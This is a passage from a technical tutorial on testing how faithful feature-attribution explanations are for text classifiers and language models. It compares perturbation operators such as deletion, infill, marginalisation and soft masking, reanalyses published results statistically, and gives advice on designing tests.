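5. If the prediction has not flipped, mask another 10 per cent and try again, stopping at 50 per cent.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh consider an attribution method more faithful if the editor needs to change fewer tokens to flip the prediction. They also record how often the prediction flips. These are the percentages for 200 film-review sentences from SST-2, using their smallest editor, Pythia-1.4B.

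| Attribution method | Masked, fine-tuned Gemma | Flipped, fine-tuned Gemma | Masked, instruction-tuned Gemma | Flipped, instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L1) | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Gradient (L2) | 33.4 | 66.5 | 41.5 | 34.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
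| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| Random tokens | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient flipped three times as many predictions as random tokens did, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. The differences were much smaller on the instruction-tuned model. With 200 sentences, the standard error of a flip rate is up to 3.5 points, so the 5-point gap between the L1 gradient and leave-one-out could easily be noise.

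The average share of masked tokens is harder to interpret than it looks, because sentences that never flip count as 50 per cent. If $f$ is the flip rate and $\bar{s}$ is the average share among the sentences that flipped, the reported average is

$$f\bar{s} + (1 - f) \times 50$$

On the fine-tuned model, this gives $\bar{s} = 25.6$ for the L1 gradient and 26.0 for random tokens. Successful edits needed almost the same number of tokens in both cases, although choosing tokens at random probably worked only on the easier sentences. Nearly all of the gradient's advantage therefore comes from flipping the prediction more often.

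The editor's main weakness is that its new text adds evidence. Suppose a classifier labels "it was a boring film" as negative because of "boring". An explanation that wrongly ranks "a" first gives the editor a gap before "boring", which it can fill with "no" or "hardly a". The prediction may then flip even though the classifier never relied on "a". The test therefore measures both where the old evidence was and where new evidence would have the most effect.

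A stronger editor can make this worse. On longer IMDB reviews with the instruction-tuned Gemma, editing random tokens flipped the prediction in 30.0 per cent of cases when the editor was Pythia-1.4B and 55.5 per cent when it was the larger GPT-J. Editing tokens chosen by the L1 gradient flipped it in 37.5 per cent of cases with Pythia-1.4B and 44.0 per cent with GPT-J, so the gradient beat random selection only with the weaker editor. Measured by the average share of tokens masked, the gradient beat random selection with both editors. Two testers who each used one editor and one measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the gradient beats random selection.

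With Pythia-1.4B as the editor, none of the six methods flipped the instruction-tuned model's predictions on AG News more often than random tokens did. The corresponding GPT-J figures appear to contain an error. Random tokens flipped 17.0 per cent of predictions, so the other 83 per cent alone should contribute at least 41.5 points to the average share, but the reported average is 39.2.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier, and that writing new versions of long texts takes a lot of computation. They tested the method only on classification.

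### Retrieval infill and averaging

An editor tries to change the label, but replacement words can also be chosen without regard to it. Basu and Chakraborty's retrieval infill takes the new words from other examples in the dataset. It needs no second model, and all of the words are real, but they may not fit together. For example, replacing "good" in "not a good film" with a word from another review could give "not a tedious film" or "not a Tuesday film".

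The borrowed words can also affect the model's prediction. This problem is particularly serious in a sufficiency test that keeps only 20 per cent of the text, because the other 80 per cent is borrowed. If those words come from a glowing review, the model may classify the result as positive regardless of which original words remain. The tester can reduce the problem by repeating the test with several source texts, balanced between the labels, and using the same sources for the explanation and the random baseline.

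Averaging over plausible words is a more principled solution. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, use a masked language model to estimate how likely each word is to fill the gap. They run the classifier on each version and weight the results by those probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, p(y \mid x_{i \leftarrow v})$$

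Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, $v$ is a possible replacement, and $x_{i \leftarrow v}$ is the text with $v$ in place of token $i$. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also averages over plausible tokens.

In the invented example, suppose that the gap in "not a ___ film" can hold three words.

| Word | Probability of the word | Probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
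| good | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 |
| bad | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |

The average probability of "negative" is 0.685, so removing "good" this way lowers the probability by 0.90 − 0.685 = 0.215. Deleting the word lowered it by only 0.05. Averaging gives "good" more credit because the average includes the case where the word is "bad", which reverses the label.

When replacements are weighted by likelihood, only a very likely one can dominate the result. An ideally trained mask would achieve this in a single run. However, the result depends on two models, and removing a predictable word, such as "time" in "a complete waste of time", still changes the score very little, as it does with a mask. Five candidates for each of ten gaps also give almost 10 million combinations, so the tester has to use a random sample.

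Testing an autoregressive model this way doesn't require access to its weights. The model's own next-token predictions are a poor source of replacements because they aren't based on any text after the gap, so a masked language model is better suited to supplying them.

### Soft perturbation

The operators so far treat a token as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead erase part of every token's embedding, and use the explanation's scores to decide how much. If token $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and an importance score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

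$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones, one for each dimension of the embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each dimension is kept with probability $q_i$. To test sufficiency, Zhao and Aletras set $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact. To test comprehensiveness, they set $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose the most.

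This method uses all of the scores, so the tester doesn't have to choose how many tokens to remove. It also distinguishes between two explanations with the same top tokens but different weights. It requires access to the embeddings and a way to convert each explanation's scores to numbers between 0 and 1. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and altering the attention scores, but both worked less well.

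Diagnosticity is how often a test rates a real explanation above random scores. On BERT-type classifiers, averaged over five attribution methods, the soft test had higher diagnosticity than removing whole tokens, with 0.529 versus 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 versus 0.349 for sufficiency. The soft test was worse for comprehensiveness on a reading-comprehension dataset and for sufficiency on AG News.

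Despite the improvement, three of the four averages are below 0.50, the score a test would get by choosing at random. Ties may be part of the reason, since the formulas set any rise in probability to zero and the diagnosticity measure does not count a tie as a success.

Some of the gain could also come from the bias mentioned earlier towards methods with higher average scores. In the extreme case, a method that gave every token a score of 1 would get a normalised score of 1 on both tests, although it would not identify which tokens matter.

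One of Zhao and Aletras's examples fits this pattern. Removing whole tokens from a news article gave almost the same comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients (0.186) as for random scores (0.194). The soft version gave 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for random scores. This gap could simply mean that Integrated Gradients assigned higher scores on average and so erased more of the text.

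### Equalising how much text remains

Huang and Chan correct this bias. If a text has $n$ tokens with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, they choose a target share $\pi$ and find the exponent $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The tester then uses $s_i^{\alpha}$ in place of $s_i$. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, increasing $\alpha$ lowers them without changing their order. The tester can find the right exponent by binary search.

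For example, suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25, and another scores them 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.50. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps an average of 1.8 words in the sufficiency test and the second keeps 2.6. With a target average score of 0.45, the first method needs an exponent of 1 and the second an exponent of 2. This makes their scores the same, so neither has an advantage.

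Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1 and report the area under the curve. On Llama and Mistral models, their attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. So a method can find the tokens whose removal harms the prediction most without finding a small set that is enough to support the prediction by itself.

The correction equalises the expected number of words, not the amount of information in them. It also can't reach every target, because a score of 0 stays at 0 for any positive exponent. If half of the tokens score 0, the test can never keep more than half of the text. Huang and Chan correct a version that keeps or zeroes each embedding as a whole, which loses the partial erasure meant to make the altered input less unusual and brings back the problems of zero embeddings.

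The model can be run on the altered text in two ways. With dynamic routing, it recalculates its attention weights, as it normally would. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original text, so a blank cannot act as an attention sink. Fixed routing may understate the importance of a word that mainly directed attention to other words, because the reused weights still include that effect.

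### Adapting the model or correcting its output

The tester can also prepare a model for whichever blank the test uses, instead of looking for a harmless one. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts masked, much as Counterfactual Training does. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the label as ROAR's can. During the test, Zheng and colleagues remove only a random sample of the explanation's tokens, which keeps the amount of masking within the range used in training.

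F-Fidelity checks its method by deliberately damaging good explanations by different amounts, so that the correct ranking is known in advance. The method recovered that ranking better than earlier tests on images, time series and text. This is more direct evidence that the method works than a high faithfulness score, although it assumes that the undamaged explanations were faithful. The tested model is still a fine-tuned copy, so the result may not apply to the original.

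*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs on altered text. "Missingness bias" is the systematic error that blanks introduce, such as a classifier that labels any mostly empty comment as toxic. The method trains a small linear layer on the outputs of the frozen model:

$$z' = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ contains the model's original scores for the labels, $z'$ contains the corrected ones, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from inputs with missing parts. On medical datasets of images, text and tables, this correction reduced the bias about as well as more demanding remedies, and sometimes better. It needs labelled examples and the model's output scores, but not the model's weights.

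The correction can't restore information that the model lost when it processed the blanks. If a classifier produces a single score for "toxic", the correction can only stretch and shift that score, so the explanation whose tokens caused the larger fall on a given comment will normally still do so afterwards. Calibration can make the size of the fall more meaningful, but it won't fix a ranking that is wrong because removing one explanation's tokens leaves stranger text behind.

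### Choosing among the alternatives

Which operator is suitable depends mainly on what access the tester has and which kind of error would do the most harm.

| Operator | What it needs | What it preserves | How it can fail | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding or end-of-text filler | Control over the input tokens | Length and positions | The model treats the filler as a boundary or an attention sink | As a second check, with random tokens under the same filler |
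| Zero embedding | Access to the embeddings | Length and positions | The blank still receives attention and fills up with nearby content | As a second check, at low levels of removal |
| Redaction prompt | An instruction-tuned model | The location of the gap | The marker suggests secrecy or bad language | When only a text interface is available |
| Attention blocking | Control over the attention mask | The positions of the remaining tokens | Information leaks if blocking starts late; gaps in position are unusual | When deletion would disrupt positions or tokenisation |
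| Counterfactual editor | A trained second model | Fluent text | The editor adds new evidence | When odd text is the main concern, with more than one editor |
| Retrieval infill | A dataset of similar texts | Length and real words | Borrowed words favour a label or don't fit | When several balanced sources are available |
| Averaging over plausible words | A masked language model and many runs | Context and grammar, in most versions | The second model guesses the missing word | For short texts and few removed tokens |
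| Soft perturbation | Access to the embeddings and scores between 0 and 1 | Positions and part of each token | Higher average scores win unless the tester equalises them | When the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order |
| F-Fidelity | Training data and a fine-tuned copy | Masking within the trained range | The copy may behave differently from the original | When comparing attribution methods in research |
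| Output calibration | Labelled examples and the output scores | The original model | It may leave a wrong ranking unchanged | When blanks push a finished classifier towards one label |

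## How the choice changes measured faithfulness

Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation if they remove words differently. For example, suppose a model labels "not a good film" as negative with probability 0.90. One tester might delete each word in turn, while another replaces each word with a filler token.

| Word removed | Probability after deletion | Fall | Probability after filler | Fall |
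|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| a | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| good | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| film | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When tokens are deleted, an explanation that ranks "not" first scores 0.80 and one that ranks "good" first scores 0.05. When tokens are replaced with the filler, the first explanation scores 0.40 and the second 0.45. The two tests use the same model and importance scores and differ only in the operator.

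A random baseline doesn't correct this. The filler leaves a probability between 0.45 and 0.50 wherever the tester puts it. The apparently clear ranking of the four words, with "good" first and "not" last, therefore depends on differences of a few percentage points that may have little to do with the words.

### Deletion and retrieval infill on seven models

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the operator matters in seven autoregressive models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four English tasks: SST-2, IMDB, AG News and e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human explanations added. They explained the models' predictions on 500 examples per task with attention and with gradients. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that each explanation ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with text from other examples. They compared the kept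 tokens with 50 random sets.

They compared the sets by normalised score retention (NSR), the share of the score that survives, as in their GPT-2 ablation. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" leaves 0.72, so the retention is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

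The win rate compares token sets from the same text, so the set that leaves the higher score normally wins and the rest of the formula makes no difference. But if the text scores lower than the empty input, the denominator is negative and the set with the lower score wins. This could cause errors when the model is a weak classifier.

The table gives the win rates for attention in per cent, with deletion first and retrieval infill second.

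| Model | SST-2 | e-SNLI | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 | 44.0 / 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 | 50.3 / 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 | 71.3 / 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 | 52.5 / 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 | 94.9 / 96.3 |
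| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 | 83.8 / 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 | 84.6 / 80.5 |

The gap is largest for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention beat 86.4 per cent of random sets under deletion but only 42.6 per cent under infill. Sampling error can't explain this, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the deletion figure runs from 82.1 to 90.7. Qwen's win rate on the same task barely changed between the two methods.

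The 44-point gap that Basu and Chakraborty emphasise is an outlier. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median of the deletion win rate minus the infill win rate is 1.7 points, or 2.4 points if the sign of each difference is ignored. The confidence interval above implies a standard error of about 2 points, so a typical gap is no larger than the noise in a single win rate. Changing the operator moved attention's win rate across 50 per cent in only three of the 28 combinations in the table, and one of those changes was 0.9 points. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers should reproduce the Llama 3.2 result before anyone relies on it.

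The effect may be larger elsewhere. The comparison leaves out fillers, which had given far lower win rates than deletion on GPT-2, and the gaps were wider in other languages. When Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test on French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic texts, the median gap in either direction was 5.2 points across the 39 combinations with results under both operators.

On IMDB, the only task with long texts, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. For Llama 3.2, the win rate was 91.8 per cent with infill and 71.3 per cent with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged input, whereas infill preserves its length. This may be right, but a short sentence also loses 80 per cent of its tokens, and one dataset isn't enough to separate the effect of length from that of IMDB's other features. Cutting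 the same reviews to several lengths would test the idea directly.

For choosing an attribution method, the methods' ranking matters more than their individual scores. On e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, attention and gradients were nearly tied under deletion, at 86.4 and 83.7 per cent. Under infill, attention fell to 42.6 per cent while gradients barely changed, at 83.4. With Llama 3.1 on the same task, gradients scored higher than attention under both deletion (97.2 to 85.2 per cent) and infill (90.1 to 74.0 per cent).

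Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They support this with cases where they consider the outcome known. In four film-review sentences, the gradient ranked a word such as "a" above the adjectives, and both operators gave a win rate of zero. In two other cases, which they call genuinely faithful, both operators gave high win rates.

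Neither set of cases is a real check. The argument from the two explanations said to be faithful is circular, because their high win rates seem to be the only evidence that they are faithful. The four failures are more persuasive, but counting them as failures assumes that a model must rely on the words a person would choose. This judges the explanations by their plausibility, and Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between plausibility and win rate.

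### Whether operators rank attribution methods alike

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared seven operators by how they rank attribution methods. The operators were deletion, the unknown-word token, the mask token, attention blocking and three counterfactual editors, which are models that rewrite the masked words to fit another label. For each sentence and operator, they ranked the methods by the share of tokens that had to change before the prediction flipped. They then measured how well each pair of operators agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

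$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With six methods, swapping the first and second gives 0.94, while swapping the first and last gives −0.43.

On the Gemma-2b that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned for the task, all seven operators agreed well with one another. On the instruction-tuned version, only the three editors agreed well. The researchers attribute the disagreement to out-of-distribution inputs, which the editors avoid because they produce fluent text.

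Ties make these correlations harder to interpret. A sentence whose prediction never flips counts as 50 per cent. With the smallest editor, each method failed to flip the instruction-tuned model's prediction for at least 65 per cent of SST-2 sentences, so several methods must often share last place. The paper's description of the ranking doesn't mention ties. If the code listed tied methods in a fixed order, two editors that both failed on a sentence would appear to agree about it perfectly.

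Even genuine agreement among the editors would not prove their ranking right. All three were trained on the same kind of masked examples and are given the label they are supposed to produce. They therefore probably all tend to flip predictions by adding new evidence, and so rank the same methods higher for leaving room to add it.

The paper's average results give a rough check of whether similar editors produce more similar rankings of the attribution methods. The table shows the rank correlation between each pair of editors on the instruction-tuned model, calculated from the average share of tokens masked for each of the six methods.

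| Editors | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B and GPT-J | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The two Pythia editors, which belong to the same family, agree almost perfectly, and GPT-J agrees with them less. We would expect this if part of the agreement came from the editors' similarity. The evidence is weak, though, because five of GPT-J's six averages on IMDB lie between 43.6 and 44.0, and noise could easily reorder them. Correlations between averages may also differ from the sentence-by-sentence correlations that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated.

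The agreement on the fine-tuned model is more informative because it includes operators with different faults. Deletion shifts positions, a filler adds a strange token, and an editor adds new evidence. These faults are unlikely to all favour the same wrong attribution method.

### When the explanation and the test share an operator

Some attribution methods work by removing words, which gives them an advantage in a test that removes words in the same way. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) showed this for input marginalisation, Kim and colleagues' method of averaging over the words that BERT suggests for a gap. Kim and colleagues had reported that input marginalisation beat leave-one-out, but their test replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's first suggestion, so BERT supplied the replacements for both the explanation and the test.

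Pham and colleagues reproduced that result on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, then added a test and a version of leave-one-out that both delete the words. Each test removes up to 20 per cent of the words, one at a time, and measures the area under the model's probability curve. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell faster.

| Test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out, padding | Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | Leave-one-out, deletion |
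|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

On both datasets, input marginalisation ranked first when the test replaced tokens with words from BERT and last when it deleted them. Leave-one-out by deletion ranked first in the deletion test on both datasets. On SST-2, the two tests' rankings of the four methods have a correlation of −0.8, so switching tests almost reverses the order. When Pham and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with words from RoBERTa, the same two methods ranked first.

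In the invented example, leave-one-out by deletion ranks "not" first and leave-one-out by filler ranks "good" first, so each scores higher than the other on the one-word test that uses its own operator. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

In the masked fine-tuning experiments on RoBERTa, leave-one-out had the advantage of altering tokens the same way the test did, but it can also do well without that. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments, leave-one-out set each token's embedding to zero, whereas the test had an editor write new words. Replacing the tokens leave-one-out picked still flipped more than twice as many of the fine-tuned model's predictions on SST-2 as replacing random tokens. A fair test of leave-one-out should likewise alter tokens in a different way than leave-one-out does.

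Pham and colleagues also compared leave-one-out and input marginalisation by retraining. They removed the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words from the SST-2 data, either deleting them or replacing them with BERT's words, and trained five new classifiers each time. Lower accuracy means a better explanation. With 10 per cent of words deleted, accuracy was 74.6 per cent for leave-one-out and 76.2 per cent for input marginalisation, compared with 89.2 per cent when the words were chosen at random. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant in this comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the other five. With six independent comparisons, the probability of at least one such result by luck is about 26 per cent, so this is close to a tie. Retraining has faults too, but these results do not support the claim that input marginalisation is better.

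### Predictable words and the number of words removed

Pham and colleagues regard the low credit that input marginalisation gives to predictable words as a deeper flaw. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $p$, that share of the average leaves the text unchanged. The fall in the classifier's probability can therefore be no larger than $1 - p$:

$$f(x) - \sum_v p(v)\, f(x_v) = \sum_{v \neq x_i} p(v)\,\big(f(x) - f(x_v)\big) \leq 1 - p$$

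Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability on the original text, $x_i$ is the original word, and $f(x_v)$ is the classifier's probability when word $v$ replaces $x_i$. BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, and its correct predictions had an average probability of more than 0.8. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so hiding that word can lower the classifier's probability by at most 0.0003.

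Whether this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The text loses almost no information without "hot", because "air balloons" implies it, so a low score is correct as a measure of that loss. But the score can be badly wrong about whether the classifier used the token "hot". The criticism is fair when the goal is to debug a classifier, because that usually requires knowing which tokens it used.

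In another check, which involved no removal test, Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer to see whether the explanations changed, as they should if they depend on the classifier. On SST-2, 71 per cent of the scores from leave-one-out by deletion changed sign, compared with 62 per cent of those from input marginalisation. This fits their argument, since randomising the classifier doesn't change BERT's predictions.

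Fluent replacements may still be worthwhile when many words are removed at once. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points across three datasets, so an unnatural gap did little harm. LIME removes about half of the words in each altered copy, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled these gaps with BERT's suggestions, LIME's explanations did better in all nine retraining comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 points.

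### Rankings under two fillers

In some experiments, changing the operator altered the scores but mostly preserved the methods' ranking. Liu and colleagues compared their three gradient-based methods, called Scopes, with Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. Semantic Scope explains the score of a particular next word, Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution over next words, and Temperature Scope explains how confident the model is. They ran the test on six models and two datasets, first with zero embeddings and then with padding. The datasets were LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and German–English translation.

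The Scopes kept their position relative to the older methods on the Llama and Qwen models, but not on the Gemma models. The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word (larger is better) for three of the 12 combinations, with zero embeddings first and padding second.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 / 1.69 | 1.20 / 0.46 | 1.67 / 0.80 |
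| Temperature Scope | 1.32 / 1.69 | 0.99 / 0.48 | 1.66 / 0.81 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 / 1.63 | 1.06 / 0.42 | 1.64 / 0.80 |
| Input times gradient | 1.28 / 1.61 | 1.17 / 0.43 | 1.56 / 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 / 1.36 | 1.34 / 0.42 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Random tokens | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.63 |

On Llama, padding made every drop larger but didn't change how the methods ranked. On translation with the larger Gemma, Integrated Gradients ranked first under zero embeddings but tied for last under padding, while Temperature Scope went from last to first. With the smaller Gemma, Integrated Gradients was far behind under zero embeddings, but all five methods were nearly identical under padding.

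Integrated Gradients may have led on the larger Gemma under the zero-embedding test partly because it also measures each token against an all-zero baseline. Its lead disappeared when the test used padding. But the same advantage should have helped it on the smaller Gemma, where it did worst under zero embeddings, so other factors must also be involved.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their main finding is robust because one of the Scopes had the best or equal best average in all 12 combinations under padding and in 11 under zero embeddings. That conclusion is reasonable for the broad claim that at least one Scope does well, but it is less useful for choosing a method for Gemma, where the best method depended on the filler. Both operators also keep a token in every position, so we can't tell from these results whether the rankings would hold under deletion.

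### Comparing operators by the errors they predict

When two operators disagree, another perturbation test may only add a third conflicting result. A better way to choose between them is to check which operator's explanations predict how the model behaves on ordinary text. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi et al., 2022) shows how this can be done, using six BERT classifiers that detect hate speech or abuse.

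They took hateful sentences about women and about Muslims and scored the word for each group on necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is high if replacing the word tends to change the prediction. Sufficiency is high if the prediction tends to stay the same when the word is kept and other words change. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure is reversed, so a low score is good. They filled the gaps with text from a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on harmless posts.

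They then ran the classifiers on complete, harmless sentences that mention the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims". If a group's name alone triggers a classifier, the classifier should wrongly flag these sentences too.

| Classifier's training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
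| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Sufficiency scores predicted the errors well. Across the six classifiers, their rank correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged was 0.88 for "women" and 0.92 for "Muslims". These correlations are imprecise because there are only six classifiers and several have the same error rate. But the errors can't be a side effect of the operator, because the harmless sentences have no gaps, masks or borrowed words.

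Balkır and colleagues also calculated both scores with mask tokens, so the two operators can be compared on the same errors. If one operator's scores predict the errors better, that is a reason to prefer it for these classifiers. The method needs a set of natural sentences that isolate one suspected tendency of the model. Balkır and colleagues could take theirs from an existing test suite for hate speech, but a tester with a film-review classifier would probably have to put a set together, for example by collecting neutral sentences that contain the word "boring".

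## Planning, checking and reporting a test

The choice between masking and deleting tokens can change the result, so a tester should make it before seeing any scores. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the gradient or Integrated Gradients better identifies the words behind two models' labels for film reviews. One model is a BERT classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews, and the other is an off-the-shelf Llama model prompted to label each review.

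### A plan for each model

The tester first writes down the question the test should answer and defines "removed", because masking and deletion measure different things. The table shows a reasonable set of choices.

| Choice | Fine-tuned BERT | Off-the-shelf Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Main operator | Mask token | Deletion of whole words, with positions renumbered |
| Second operator | Attention blocking | Retrieval infill, from reviews with both labels |
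| Text that may change | The review, but no special tokens | The review, but not the instruction or chat template |
| Score | Probability of the predicted label | The predicted label's share of the two labels' combined probability, plus its raw probability |
| Checks on altered reviews | Accuracy after random masking; MaSF | Accuracy after random deletion; the likelihood threshold |

The second operator should have different faults from the main one. Retrieval infill keeps the length that deletion changes, although it adds borrowed words.

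For a few disputed words, the tester can also average over every possible replacement, using only the tested model. Its next-token predictions ignore the text after the gap, but *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* corrects for this with Bayes' rule, which favours candidates that make the following text more probable:

$$\Pr(v \mid x_{-i}) \propto \Pr(v \mid x_{<i})\, \Pr(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

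Here $v$ is a candidate token for position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ and $x_{>i}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after that position. The average covers the whole vocabulary, so calculating it directly takes tens of thousands of model runs for each removed token.

The test then has six steps.

1. Set aside 100 reviews for a pilot and 500 others for the main test.
2. In the pilot, remove 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words at random and measure accuracy under each operator. Choose a level at which the model still does much better than chance.
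3. Run the other checks on reviews altered according to the explanations, since these may be odder than randomly altered ones.
4. Read about 20 altered reviews to catch software errors.
5. In the main test, remove the explanation's words and 50 random sets from each review, under both operators.
6. Calculate a separate win rate for each operator.

These invented win rates show how to interpret the results.

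| Method | BERT, masking | BERT, attention blocking | Llama, deletion | Llama, infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 71% | 68% | 62% | 51% |
| Integrated Gradients | 58% | 60% | 55% | 58% |

The gradient does better on BERT under both operators, so the tester can reasonably prefer it for that model. On Llama, the two operators rank the methods in opposite orders, so the test hasn't settled which method is better. Averaging the operators would give both methods 56.5 per cent on Llama and hide the disagreement. Basu and Chakraborty's algorithm averages over operators before calculating a win rate, although they mostly report each operator separately.

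### Cost and precision

Testing one attribution method at one level of removal, with 500 reviews, two operators and 51 token sets per review (one from the explanation and 50 random), takes 500 × 2 × 51 = 51,000 runs on altered text. With another 500 runs on the original reviews, the test takes about 43 minutes at 20 runs a second. Five levels of removal would need 255,000 altered runs. The random sets don't depend on the explanation, so a second attribution method can reuse their results and adds only 1,000 runs per level, provided its token sets are the same size.

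Producing the explanations can take more computation than testing them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that LIME did better with 1,000 altered copies of each text than with 100, but improved little more with 3,000. Explaining 500 reviews with 1,000 copies each takes 500,000 runs of the model.

An average win rate over 500 reviews has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty call any win rate below 50 per cent "anti-faithful", and 18 of their 56 English results under deletion fall into that group. Seven of the 18 are within two standard errors of 50 per cent, so chance could explain them.

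Adding reviews improves precision much more than adding random sets. Suppose the true win rates of individual reviews average 50 per cent and have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 500 reviews, the standard error of the average win rate is 1.37 points with 50 random sets per review and 1.46 points with ten. With ten sets, the tester could cover about 2,300 reviews in the same 51,000 runs, lowering the standard error to 0.68 points. This works only if the extra explanations take little compute to produce. Judging a single explanation still requires many random sets, because with ten its p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

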